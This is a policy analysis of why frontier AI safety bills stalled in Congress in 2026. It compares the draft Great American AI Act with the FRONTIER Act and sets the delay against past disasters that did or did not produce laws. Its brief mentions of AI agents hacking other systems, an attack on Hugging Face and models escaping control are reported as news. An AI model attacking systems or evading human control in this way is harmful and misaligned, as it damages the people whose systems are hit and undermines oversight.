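Democrats and many safety advocates would have to give up state laws already in force in exchange for federal rules that an unsympathetic administration might not enforce. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that Obernolte and Trahan's first draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union jointly gave the draft a "hard no".

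So Democrats oppose a bill with broad preemption, and Republicans oppose one without it. Waiting doesn't clearly help, because each new state law gives companies another reason to want a single federal law but also adds to the number of people who would lose something if state laws were preempted. A deal probably requires federal duties strict enough to make up for the state laws it overrides, and preemption narrow enough that states keep most of their powers.

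### The June draft and the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members from each party, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office lists provisions ranging from frontier safety to scholarships, forecasting prizes and a review of how data centres cool their chips. The draft would have required employers planning mass layoffs to say whether AI was a substantial factor. But it put no general duties on businesses that use AI in important decisions, so the supermarket in the hiring example could have kept using its ranking tool as before.

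The frontier rules resembled California's but added outside audits. IAPP noted that private auditors would check a model after it had finished training, and that no agency could veto its release. Democrats split between those who wanted to compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation, and a leading House Democrat undercut the draft within days, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

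The sponsors then separated the frontier rules from the rest and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Representative Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The table compares the June summary with the new bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and its summary (Representative Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

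| | Great American AI Act (draft, June) | FRONTIER Act (bill, July) |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier models, workforce, cybersecurity, research | Frontier models |
| Large developers | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one that meets federal minimum requirements |
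| Outside checks | A licensed private verifier audits each large developer | Yearly audit; for the very largest developers, a licensed verifier also reports at least every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours (to law enforcement) for the same imminent risks |
| Emergency powers | None | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days |
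| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No provision |
| State laws | Preempts laws aimed at developing AI models, for three years | Preempts state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Maximum fine | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

(The summary of the July bill mentions no end date for its preemption, though Roll Call described it in September as lasting three years.)

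Representative Trahan's office says the narrower preemption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. State child safety, privacy and consumer protection laws would survive. But the clause targets the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the loss would fall entirely on those who care about catastrophic risk, while most people who care about state AI laws would lose nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticised the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

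In return, safety advocates would get a stricter law than California's. A violation lasting a month could cost a developer up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The bill also makes "loss of control" of a model reportable even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which California's emergency office decided the state's law did not cover.

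OpenAI disclosed that attack the same week the sponsors introduced the bill. In a statement from Representative Trahan's office, one of the sponsors, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The attack gave the sponsors a good argument, but most of the bill's frontier rules were already in the June draft.

### The executive branch moves first

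In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company initially gave it only to selected organisations. About eight weeks later Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the order to the day before OpenAI published its proposal for a federal law on 2 June. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release.

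The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the government soon intervened in the release of models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

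Baumgartner and Jones would call this a change of venue. Congress had not decided whether the government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so trade and security officials decided. They could use an existing law, without needing 60 senators or a settlement with the states. Mythos also changed the image of a frontier model, at least among these officials, from a product to something closer to a weapon. These changes did not require any deaths, although the danger was much easier to see than in 2023.

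Executive action can make a law seem unnecessary. When Trump rejected new AI rules in September, he said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over these companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, drew the opposite conclusion, telling Roll Call he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted "a little more process around it".

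The FRONTIER Act would go further than Hawley's suggestion. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. A developer could demand a hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to court. The summary of the June draft, released eight days before the action against Anthropic, has nothing like this. The sponsors probably added the clause at least partly because of what happened to Anthropic, though other negotiations that summer could also explain it.

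Fast executive action has drawbacks. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what standard a model has to meet. A later president could also drop the arrangement.

### September as a test of the focusing-event account

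Birkland argues that an alarming event should push an issue up the agenda, but that a law follows only if a policy window also opens. If Congress had ignored the autumn's events, that would have been evidence against this account, but the lack of a law alone is not.

The alarm had several sources. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and further hacks by AI agents followed. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios recounted in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Congress then had about three weeks of work left before the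 midterm elections:

- 10 September: Senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week, reported Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
- 11 September: The negotiators were disagreeing again about how far to go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026).
- 13 and 14 September: Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned against smothering American innovation. Trump then called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".
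- 15 September: Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, asked for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. Their letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
- 16 September: The window for a law before the elections was "essentially shut", wrote Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.
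- 29 September: Cruz and Klobuchar, the main negotiators, said the talks were at a standstill and their committee would not act before the elections, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked a safety bill by Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia.

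The early steps of Birkland's account fit these events well. Within about a week of the employees' warnings, members were founding a caucus and promoting bills they had already written, and several of the proposals addressed the dangers in the news. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted powerful models to have a kill switch. Senate negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). But Thune, by now the majority leader, and Klobuchar had worked on AI legislation since 2023, so the alarm doesn't fully explain the momentum of 10 September.

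It is doubtful that Coxon's resignation was a focusing event on its own, because it did no harm and experts had already argued about extinction for years. The hacks fit the definition better, and the resignation and the hacks probably reinforced each other.

Opponents tried to contain the alarm, as Birkland's account also predicts. Johnson said the companies could "self-police". Some of the doubt came from the left. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that the companies' high spending could be the real reason for the slowdown calls, and asked why Democrats didn't just use existing laws. A company's motives are weak evidence of whether its agents can break into other people's systems, but the suspicion made it easier to dismiss the whole alarm as self-interest.

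### Why the talks stopped

The Senate negotiators never agreed on a text. The FRONTIER Act was complete by then, but it was in the House, where Johnson controlled the schedule and planned no action on AI before members left for a six-week recess. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

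Committees also competed for jurisdiction over AI. The FRONTIER Act would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give testing to the Energy Department, and Lieu and Moran's would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Different committees oversee each department, so the choice of department matters to them. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, summarises a *New York Times* report that this rivalry was slowing legislation, but goes further and blames the delay on jurisdiction rather than policy. That seems too strong, since Cruz, Klobuchar and Cantwell also disagreed over substance.

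Trump's opposition made any deal less valuable, because he could veto the bill. Few Republicans wanted to cast a politically risky vote for a bill he might reject. Even Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who disputed the word "hoax", thought regulation should start with the industry.

Members most readily cited the calendar as an obstacle. It explains the inaction in September fairly well, but Congress returned after the 3 November elections and had still passed no frontier AI law by 5 December. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with his own kill-switch bill, had predicted in September that passing an AI bill would probably be impossible in the weeks after the elections too.

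Opposition from Trump and Johnson is the best single explanation for the lack of a law, but the missing text better explains why the Senate could not even hold a committee vote. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and at least one finished proposal, but not enough political will among the people who could stop a bill.

Solender notes that Congress cooperates across party lines most often during crises, and gives the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022 as examples. The first two were only loosely connected to the crises of the time, and President Biden supported all three. The three laws are therefore weak evidence that alarm can get a law past an unwilling president.

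### The Congress that meets in January

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. Every bill from the current Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse, but members can reintroduce them. Obernolte and Trahan have already released a revised outline that would create an Office of AI Security within the Commerce Department. Amodei published a stricter plan in November that would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

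Several senators want a select committee, a special panel outside the usual committee structure. Ruben Gallego of Arizona filed a resolution in September to create one that could subpoena AI executives. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan version on the day the talks stalled (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado urged both candidates for majority leader to consider the idea. He also asked them for a plan from day one, which might go as far as banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people directing the work.

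A select committee would give AI safety a permanent source of hearings and staff, but it might not settle the rivalry over legislation. Senator Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that the new panel would "complement" existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), which would presumably keep their power over bills.

Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and two-thirds of the House. If the Senate has a 50% chance of passing a serious frontier bill by the end of 2027, the House has an 80% chance of passing the same text, and there is a 40% chance that Trump signs it or Congress overrides his veto, the chance of a law is 16%.

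These are rough guesses, and the last matters most. Trump has wanted a federal law that preempts state laws since 2025, so he might sign a frontier bill that includes preemption. Democrats would then have to make much the same concession as before, despite their majorities.

### A missed window or a slow start

On one reading, Congress missed its chance to legislate. Alarm was high in September and members of both parties wanted to act, but the Senate had no agreed text. By the time the new Congress meets, four months will have passed, and Downs's issue-attention cycle suggests that interest will fade as companies and senators work out what strict rules would cost. Trump can wait for that to happen, because he does not leave office until January 2029.

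On the other reading, September was an early stage of a slower change. Press coverage, public concern and hearings on AI may be rising together, as they did for crime in the 1960s. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the result is weak evidence of their views on preemption or audits. Politicians' actions after the first alarm had passed are stronger evidence. Two weeks after the elections, Hickenlooper named AI safety as one of three priorities for the new majority, alongside affordability and accountability. New incidents have also kept the subject in the news. On 5 December, nearly three months after the first alarm peaked, the FBI warned of AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure.

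The second reading seems somewhat more likely to hold for attention than for law. Congress probably never had a good chance of passing a statute in September, because Trump and Johnson both opposed one. Their opposition also means that attention can stay high through 2027 without producing a law. A committee vote on an agreed Senate text early in the new session would be better evidence of lasting change than more hearings. A second collapse over preemption in that period would favour the first reading.

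## When disasters have and have not produced safety laws

Three months after the alarm of September 2026, Congress had not passed an AI safety law, a short wait by the standard of earlier disasters. In 1962 Congress tightened the drug laws 87 days after a newspaper story about thalidomide. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 led to a law after about 17 months. After the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, a majority of senators voted for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the proposal failed.

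### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He mainly wanted lower prices. John Swann, the historian of the US Food and Drug Administration, recounts in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that a former company executive surprised the hearings by remarking that some heavily advertised drugs simply did not work. Since 1938 the law had required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it was effective. (The 1938 law had itself been stuck in Congress until a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.)

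Kefauver's 1961 bill combined measures against high drug prices with stricter testing rules. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it. President Kennedy asked Congress in March 1962 to require proof that drugs work, but did not support Kefauver's price measures. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee weakened the bill, after administration officials and committee staff agreed on cuts at a meeting Kefauver was not told about.

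Thalidomide was a sedative that a German company started selling in the 1950s, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, often stunted or missing limbs, in an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 babies worldwide. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell it. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was too weak. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to the birth defects.

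The American public heard little about this for months. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, told FDA officials and then Congress about them. Only a couple of short press reports followed. In July Kefauver's staff gave the story to the *Washington Post*, which reported Kelsey's resistance on its front page on 15 July. Kefauver wanted to revive his bill, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. It then came out that the American company had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for "trials". Seventeen affected babies were born in the United States, some to women who had obtained the drug abroad.

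The House approved the final bill 347 to 0 on 4 October (Voteview, *87th Congress > House > Vote 226*), and Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Time's *Medicine* (1962) attributed the law's passage to the national shock rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation.

The figure of 87 days makes Congress look faster than it was, because the law passed almost eleven months after the discovery in Germany. The medical facts barely changed between April and July, but in July Senator Kefauver, who had an unfinished bill, chose when and how to release them. Birkland's account treats a focusing event as something that happens to campaigners, who then use it, but Kefauver did a good deal to turn this one into a public event.

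### A law written for an older complaint

The law's main new rule required companies to prove that a drug works. This would not have stopped thalidomide, because it seemed to be an effective sedative. Kelsey had kept it off the market under the existing safety rule. The effectiveness rule addressed the complaint raised in Kefauver's hearings, before almost anyone in Congress had heard of thalidomide.

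Other parts of the law did address the disaster. Under the old law, a drug was approved automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days, and the new law required the agency's explicit approval. Companies also had to test a drug on animals, including pregnant ones, before giving it to people, and patients in trials had to consent. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the agency drafted some of the additions specifically to prevent another thalidomide disaster.

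The consent and monitoring rules would have made it much harder to hand out 2.5 million tablets as an experiment. The value of the animal tests is more debatable. According to *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. It does cause them in rabbits, so the result would have depended on which animals the company used.

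Congress removed most of what Kefauver had originally proposed, including most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, as recounted in *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. The requirement to prove effectiveness probably survived because it sounded like drug safety and already had the president's support. A measure could evidently benefit from the alarm without fixing the problem in the news, but some apparent connection helped. Similarly, Canada's ban on social media accounts for children gained attention from a shooting that had a different link to technology.

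### Exxon Valdez and fourteen years of failed bills

Oil spill legislation stalled for much longer than Kefauver's bill. Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat who chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee, had worked on it since 1975. As Jones (1989) recounted in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, his committee approved a broad bill in every Congress, and the full House passed one in five of the six Congresses from 1977 to 1988. The bills would have made polluters liable for damage and created an industry-financed fund to compensate victims when the polluter could not or did not pay.

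The main obstacle was preemption. The House generally wanted one federal system to replace state liability laws and cleanup funds. Coastal states wanted to keep their own, and the bill the Senate passed in 1986 did not preempt any state law.

Several oil spills did not settle this. In December 1976 the tanker *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Nantucket and leaked about 8.5 million gallons of oil. The House passed a bill nine months later, but the Senate passed a different one ten days before the session ended, which left no time to reconcile them. A tanker lost 68 million gallons off France in 1978, and a blown-out well off Mexico leaked at least 125 million starting in 1979. Then the discovery of buried chemical waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, turned Congress's attention to toxic waste. Supporters attached the oil provisions to the resulting waste bill, but negotiators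 dropped them.

Between 1973 and 1978, Congress passed separate liability rules for oil from the Alaska pipeline, deepwater ports and offshore wells, while a broad oil liability bill failed. AI legislation has followed a similar pattern.

Jones introduced that year's version on 16 March 1989, according to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. Eight days later the Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. In June, Jones's committee still voted 26 to 16 to keep preempting state liability laws. The full House rejected that position in November by 279 votes to 143, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws*. The American Petroleum Institute, the main industry group, urged President Bush to veto the bill in that form.

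*How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, 2010) describes the bargaining that followed. Bush threatened to veto the bill unless it capped liability, and he got a cap of $75 million. The industry eventually supported the act, and both chambers passed the final version unanimously. A Republican lawyer who worked on the bill said it took so long partly because 1989 was not an election year, so there was time.

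The spill broke the deadlock by making supporters of preemption give way entirely on state liability laws. The act does not stop states from imposing additional liability or requirements for oil spills, according to a clause quoted in a court opinion published by Justia. In 2000, however, the Supreme Court ruled that other federal law still displaced several of Washington State's rules on how tankers operate. A disaster could therefore also settle the dispute over preempting state AI laws, but the oil case does not imply that the states would win again.

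Congress did not change the $75 million cap on liability after the next great spill. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez had. Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency, and wanted to pass a bill removing the cap. Republicans and some Democrats from oil states argued that unlimited liability would ruin smaller companies. The Senate leader postponed a vote in August, and Congress never passed the bill. BP had promised to pay more than the cap required, which may have made the change seem less urgent.

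### Sandy Hook and the narrower law of 2022

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Pat Toomey, a Republican from Pennsylvania, proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. Campaigners had wanted such a change for years, polls showed very broad support, and President Obama supported it.

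On 17 April 2013 the background check proposal won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. It had 55 supporters, but the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, switched his vote to no at the last minute so that he could call another vote (Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013)). Four Republicans voted yes and five Democrats, including Reid, voted no, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97*. The 60-vote rule was the immediate cause of the defeat, but the Republican House would probably have stopped the measure anyway. The Senate rejected the same proposal 50 to 48 in December 2015, amid more shootings, The Durango Herald reported.

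A federal gun law did pass after another school shooting. On 24 May 2022 an 18-year-old gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act 32 days later. The act added checks of juvenile records for buyers under 21, funded state programmes for taking guns from dangerous people, and paid for mental health care and school safety. It did not extend background checks to all private sales. The bill got 65 votes in the Senate, including 15 from Republicans.

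The friction theory predicts a big law after a big enough shock, and the Oil Pollution Act fits that prediction. The 2022 gun law looks more like a response to the particular harm legislators were facing. Its rule for buyers under 21 covered people of the attacker's age, and its sponsors left out the proposal that had failed twice.

| Event | Harm | State of the proposal | Result in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
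| Thalidomide, 1962 | 17 affected births in the US, thousands abroad | Bill already in the Senate, weakened in committee | Law 87 days after the front-page story |
| *Argo Merchant*, 1976 | 8.5 million gallons of oil | A committee had approved a bill that August | Each chamber passed a different bill |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil | Bill introduced eight days earlier | Law after about 17 months |
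| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths and well over 100 million gallons of oil | New bill to lift the liability cap | Cap not lifted |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | 26 people killed at the school | Older idea, rewritten as a compromise | 54 of the 60 votes needed |
| Uvalde, 2022 | 21 people killed | Narrow package, negotiated afterwards | Law after 32 days |

The size of the harm doesn't predict whether a safety law follows, though gallons spilled are a poor measure of harm. Winds carried most of the *Argo Merchant*'s oil out to sea, while oil from the *Exxon Valdez* fouled a long stretch of the Alaskan coast in front of television cameras.

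### What Birkland found

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It measures news attention by coverage in the *New York Times* and congressional attention by testimony at hearings. It also examines which groups testified and what they talked about, making it possible to separate the size of the reaction from its content.

In Birkland's summary of the book, more damage and more news coverage generally went with more attention to the problem, but the politics of each field strongly affected what came next. An organised community of scientists and engineers wanted earthquake research and safer buildings, and after an earthquake they could tell Congress what to do about the next one. Hurricanes often did more damage, but there was no comparable group for them, so hearings focused on relief for the victims. The Three Mile Island nuclear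 accident of 1979 caused little direct injury, yet it set off a long fight because supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already organised.

A disaster can lead to a hearing, but someone has to bring a proposal. Otherwise legislators tend to fall back on a familiar response, usually sending money. Kefauver and Jones both had bills ready, and Kefauver also had a way to publicize the story.

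This explanation doesn't fully account for Sandy Hook, after which gun-control advocates were organised and had a finished bill but still lost. Organised opposition also matters. Millions of gun owners vote partly on gun policy, whereas few people vote to protect oil companies' liability limits. That may be why the opposition softened after the Exxon Valdez spill but held after Sandy Hook. It doesn't explain why legislation failed after Deepwater Horizon, which Mulkern's sources attribute more to the parties having moved further apart since 1990.

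### How often disasters change policy

Larger studies are a useful check on these famous cases. Christopher Poliquin of the University of California, Los Angeles, and two colleagues collected more than 20,000 gun bills and nearly 3,200 gun laws from 1990 to 2014 in the 50 states. They compared states that had a mass shooting with states that did not. In the year after a shooting, legislatures in the affected states considered 15% more gun bills.

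The laws that passed were often the opposite of what gun control campaigners wanted. The number of laws loosening gun restrictions rose sharply where Republicans controlled the legislature, while the study found no clear effect on the number of laws where Democrats did. A shooting seems to have given each side a reason to promote the bills it already favoured, and the party in power decided which of them passed. Alarm about AI could likewise help a government that wants to respond by cutting rules, for instance to let defenders build stronger systems faster.

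*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined natural disasters in 85 countries. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness. The researchers compared average scores for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015 to see whether countries improved more if their disasters in the first period were worse or more frequent than their own long-term average.

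Most of the countries reported progress, but it bore little relation to how many disasters they had suffered, how many people had died or how much money they had lost. If anything, the countries hit harder reported slightly less progress. Chile and Japan both had exceptionally deadly years, yet Chile's score rose by 0.85 points and Japan's hardly changed.

This is good evidence against assuming that disasters normally lead to reform, but weaker evidence on whether they sometimes do. Governments scored themselves, average scores changed by only about a fifth of a point, and the scores measure administrative progress more than new laws. Floods and earthquakes also rarely involve an obvious company to regulate, unlike disasters caused by a drug, an oil tanker or an AI agent.

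### The disasters that changed nothing

Most accounts of how safety laws come about start with a law and look back for the disaster that led to it. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a legal article, gives a typical list: Love Canal led to the Superfund law on toxic waste, the chemical leak at Bhopal in India led to a law on emergency planning, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to the oil act. All three links are real, but this method misses disasters like the *Argo Merchant* oil spill, which led to no comprehensive law and which few people now remember.

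Suppose that over 40 years a field has 8 years with a serious disaster and 32 without. Congress passes a major safety law after 2 of the disasters, and in 4 of the quiet years. The chance of a law is then 25% in a disaster year and 12.5% in a quiet one, so a disaster doubles the chance. Yet three-quarters of the disasters lead to no major law, and two-thirds of the laws pass in quiet years. A historian who collects only the cases where a law followed a disaster will find two, and may conclude that safety laws come from disasters.

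The numbers are invented, but they show why the famous cases alone aren't enough to estimate how much disasters help safety laws pass. An estimate needs all four groups, including the years with neither a disaster nor a law. The study of 85 countries comes closer to this because it includes countries regardless of what their disasters led to.

Even when a disaster is rightly linked to a law, it can draw attention away from the law's other causes. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that too much attention to one harmful drug, even thalidomide, can hide problems in the regulator that began earlier and outlast the reform. In 1962, the story of Kelsey and thalidomide overshadowed the three years of hearings that had produced the effectiveness rule.

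Some important safety laws passed without a disaster. Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets in 1965, the year after the surgeon general published a report on smoking and disease. In 1966 it created federal safety standards for cars. Close to 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, but in thousands of separate crashes rather than a single focusing event. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had attacked the car industry the year before, and General Motors then admitted to having him investigated.

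Like California's veto of SB 1047, that scandal revealed no new danger, so it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. But it embarrassed a powerful opponent while Congress was already considering a bill, which may help a bill's sponsors as much as a disaster would.

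## What the cases have in common: why broad AI bills stall

Most of the AI bills of the past five years passed, shrank or died without a disaster, so ordinary politics must mainly explain what happened to them. In the table, "strict" means companies would have had to assess and reduce risks or face serious penalties. "Light" means mostly disclosure requirements, or duties with small penalties. A dash marks cases with no clear successor.

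| Proposal | Scope | Where it stopped | Immediate cause | Narrower law afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AIDA (2022) | Broad, strict | House committee | Prorogation | Not yet; two bills before Parliament |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 (2024) | Broad, strict | After signing | Dispute over duties and liability, then a lawsuit | Yes, SB 26-189 |
| Connecticut, SB 2 (2024 and 2025) | Broad, strict | House floor, twice | Governor's opposition | — |
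| Virginia, HB 2094 (2025) | Broad, strict | Governor's desk | Veto | — |
| Texas, first draft of TRAIGA (2024) | Broad, strict | Sponsor replaced it | Objections to its cost | Yes, HB 149 |
| US Congress, Thune–Klobuchar bill | Broad, mixed | Senate floor | No vote before Congress ended | Yes, on intimate images |
| European Union, AI Act (2024) | Broad, strict | High-risk duties postponed after passage | Late standards, worries about competitiveness | No; the act remains in force |
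| South Korea, AI Basic Act (2024) | Broad, light | In force on schedule | None | No |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 (2023) | Broad, strict | Committee in the second chamber | Disputes over copyright and costs | Only on children's online safety |
| Australia, mandatory guardrails (2024) | Broad, strict | Before any bill | Ministers dropped the plan | Planned for 2027 |
| Britain, promised bill (2024) | Frontier, no published draft | Before any bill | Ministers held it back | Only on sexual deepfakes |
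| California, SB 1047 (2024) | Frontier, strict | Governor's desk | Veto | Yes, SB 53 |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act (2026) | Frontier, strict | House, no vote | Opposition from the Speaker and the president | Not yet |
| California, New York and Illinois (2025–26) | Frontier, mostly light | All signed | None | No |

Only one of the ten broad proposals, South Korea's, took full effect on schedule. But three of the six frontier proposals have also stalled, although the FRONTIER Act doesn't lapse until January. Narrow bills about particular uses have trouble too. MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* found that targeted bills on insurance, renting and employment were struggling alongside the comprehensive ones.

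In the successor laws, legislators mostly cut duties rather than the range of industries covered. Colorado's replacement and Texas's HB 149 still apply to employers, banks and landlords.

### Too many opponents for one bill

The simplest explanation is that each extra provision gives someone else a reason to stop the bill. If each provision has an independent 10% chance of drawing an opponent who can block the whole bill, then a bill with *n* provisions has a 0.9ⁿ chance of drawing no such opponent. That chance is 73% for three provisions and 35% for ten.

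Treating the risks as independent is unrealistic, because a trade association that dislikes impact assessments probably dislikes audits too. If instead half of all legislative sessions pose no risk to any provision and the other half pose a 20% risk to each, the average risk per provision is still 10%, but the ten-provision bill now survives 55% of the time. The three-provision bill's chance barely rises, to 76%. The simple calculation therefore exaggerates how much breadth hurts a bill if the same people object to everything. It could also understate the harm, since several opponents who are too weak to block a bill separately may block it together.

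Sponsors can also drop a provision before it causes the whole bill to fail. Capriglione did this in Texas, and his bill became law within six months of its first filing.

Bundling can even help provisions pass, by allowing trades. Suppose there are three equal blocs of legislators, each with one favourite provision that it values at 3 and that each of the other blocs values at −1. As separate bills, all three provisions lose by two blocs to one. In a single bill, each bloc gains 3 and loses 2, so everyone votes yes. If the other blocs value each provision at −2 instead, each bloc gains 3 and loses 4, and the package fails.

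South Korea's mix of industrial support and safeguards resembles the successful trade. AIDA's attachment to a disputed privacy bill doesn't.

Pass rates give this explanation some support. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) sorted 386 state bills from 2025 into three themes. States had passed 38.6% of the bills on responsible governance, 15.5% of those on transparency and trust, and a still smaller share of those protecting individuals. The researchers suspect that the governance bills did well because they mostly concerned government's own operations. If so, the result reflects who bears the burden of a bill as much as how many people object to it.

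They also found more failures in states with highly educated workforces, and attribute this to more ambitious and complex bills that split the interested parties. That may be right, but their six explanatory measures describe a state's economy, workforce and politics, and none measures how complex a bill is.

### Disputed definitions and changing technology

Vague wording seems to slow bills down and give opponents respectable arguments, but it does not look like the main reason any bill in the table died. Definitions caused trouble in Canada, where the first draft did not say what "high-impact" meant, and in Colorado, where nobody could agree on how much a tool had to influence a decision. However, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though it had a numerical threshold, and South Korea's Assembly passed a loosely worded act and left the details to a ministry.

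Technological change explains part of Canada's delay and the EU's crisis of November 2023, but not much else. ChatGPT appeared while Canada and the EU were still working on their bills, and both had to add rules for general-purpose models. The EU passed its law anyway. In Virginia and Connecticut, the objections were about cost and competition, and Colorado's legislature took only four weeks, too little time for new technology to make the bill outdated.

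### Organised firms and their money

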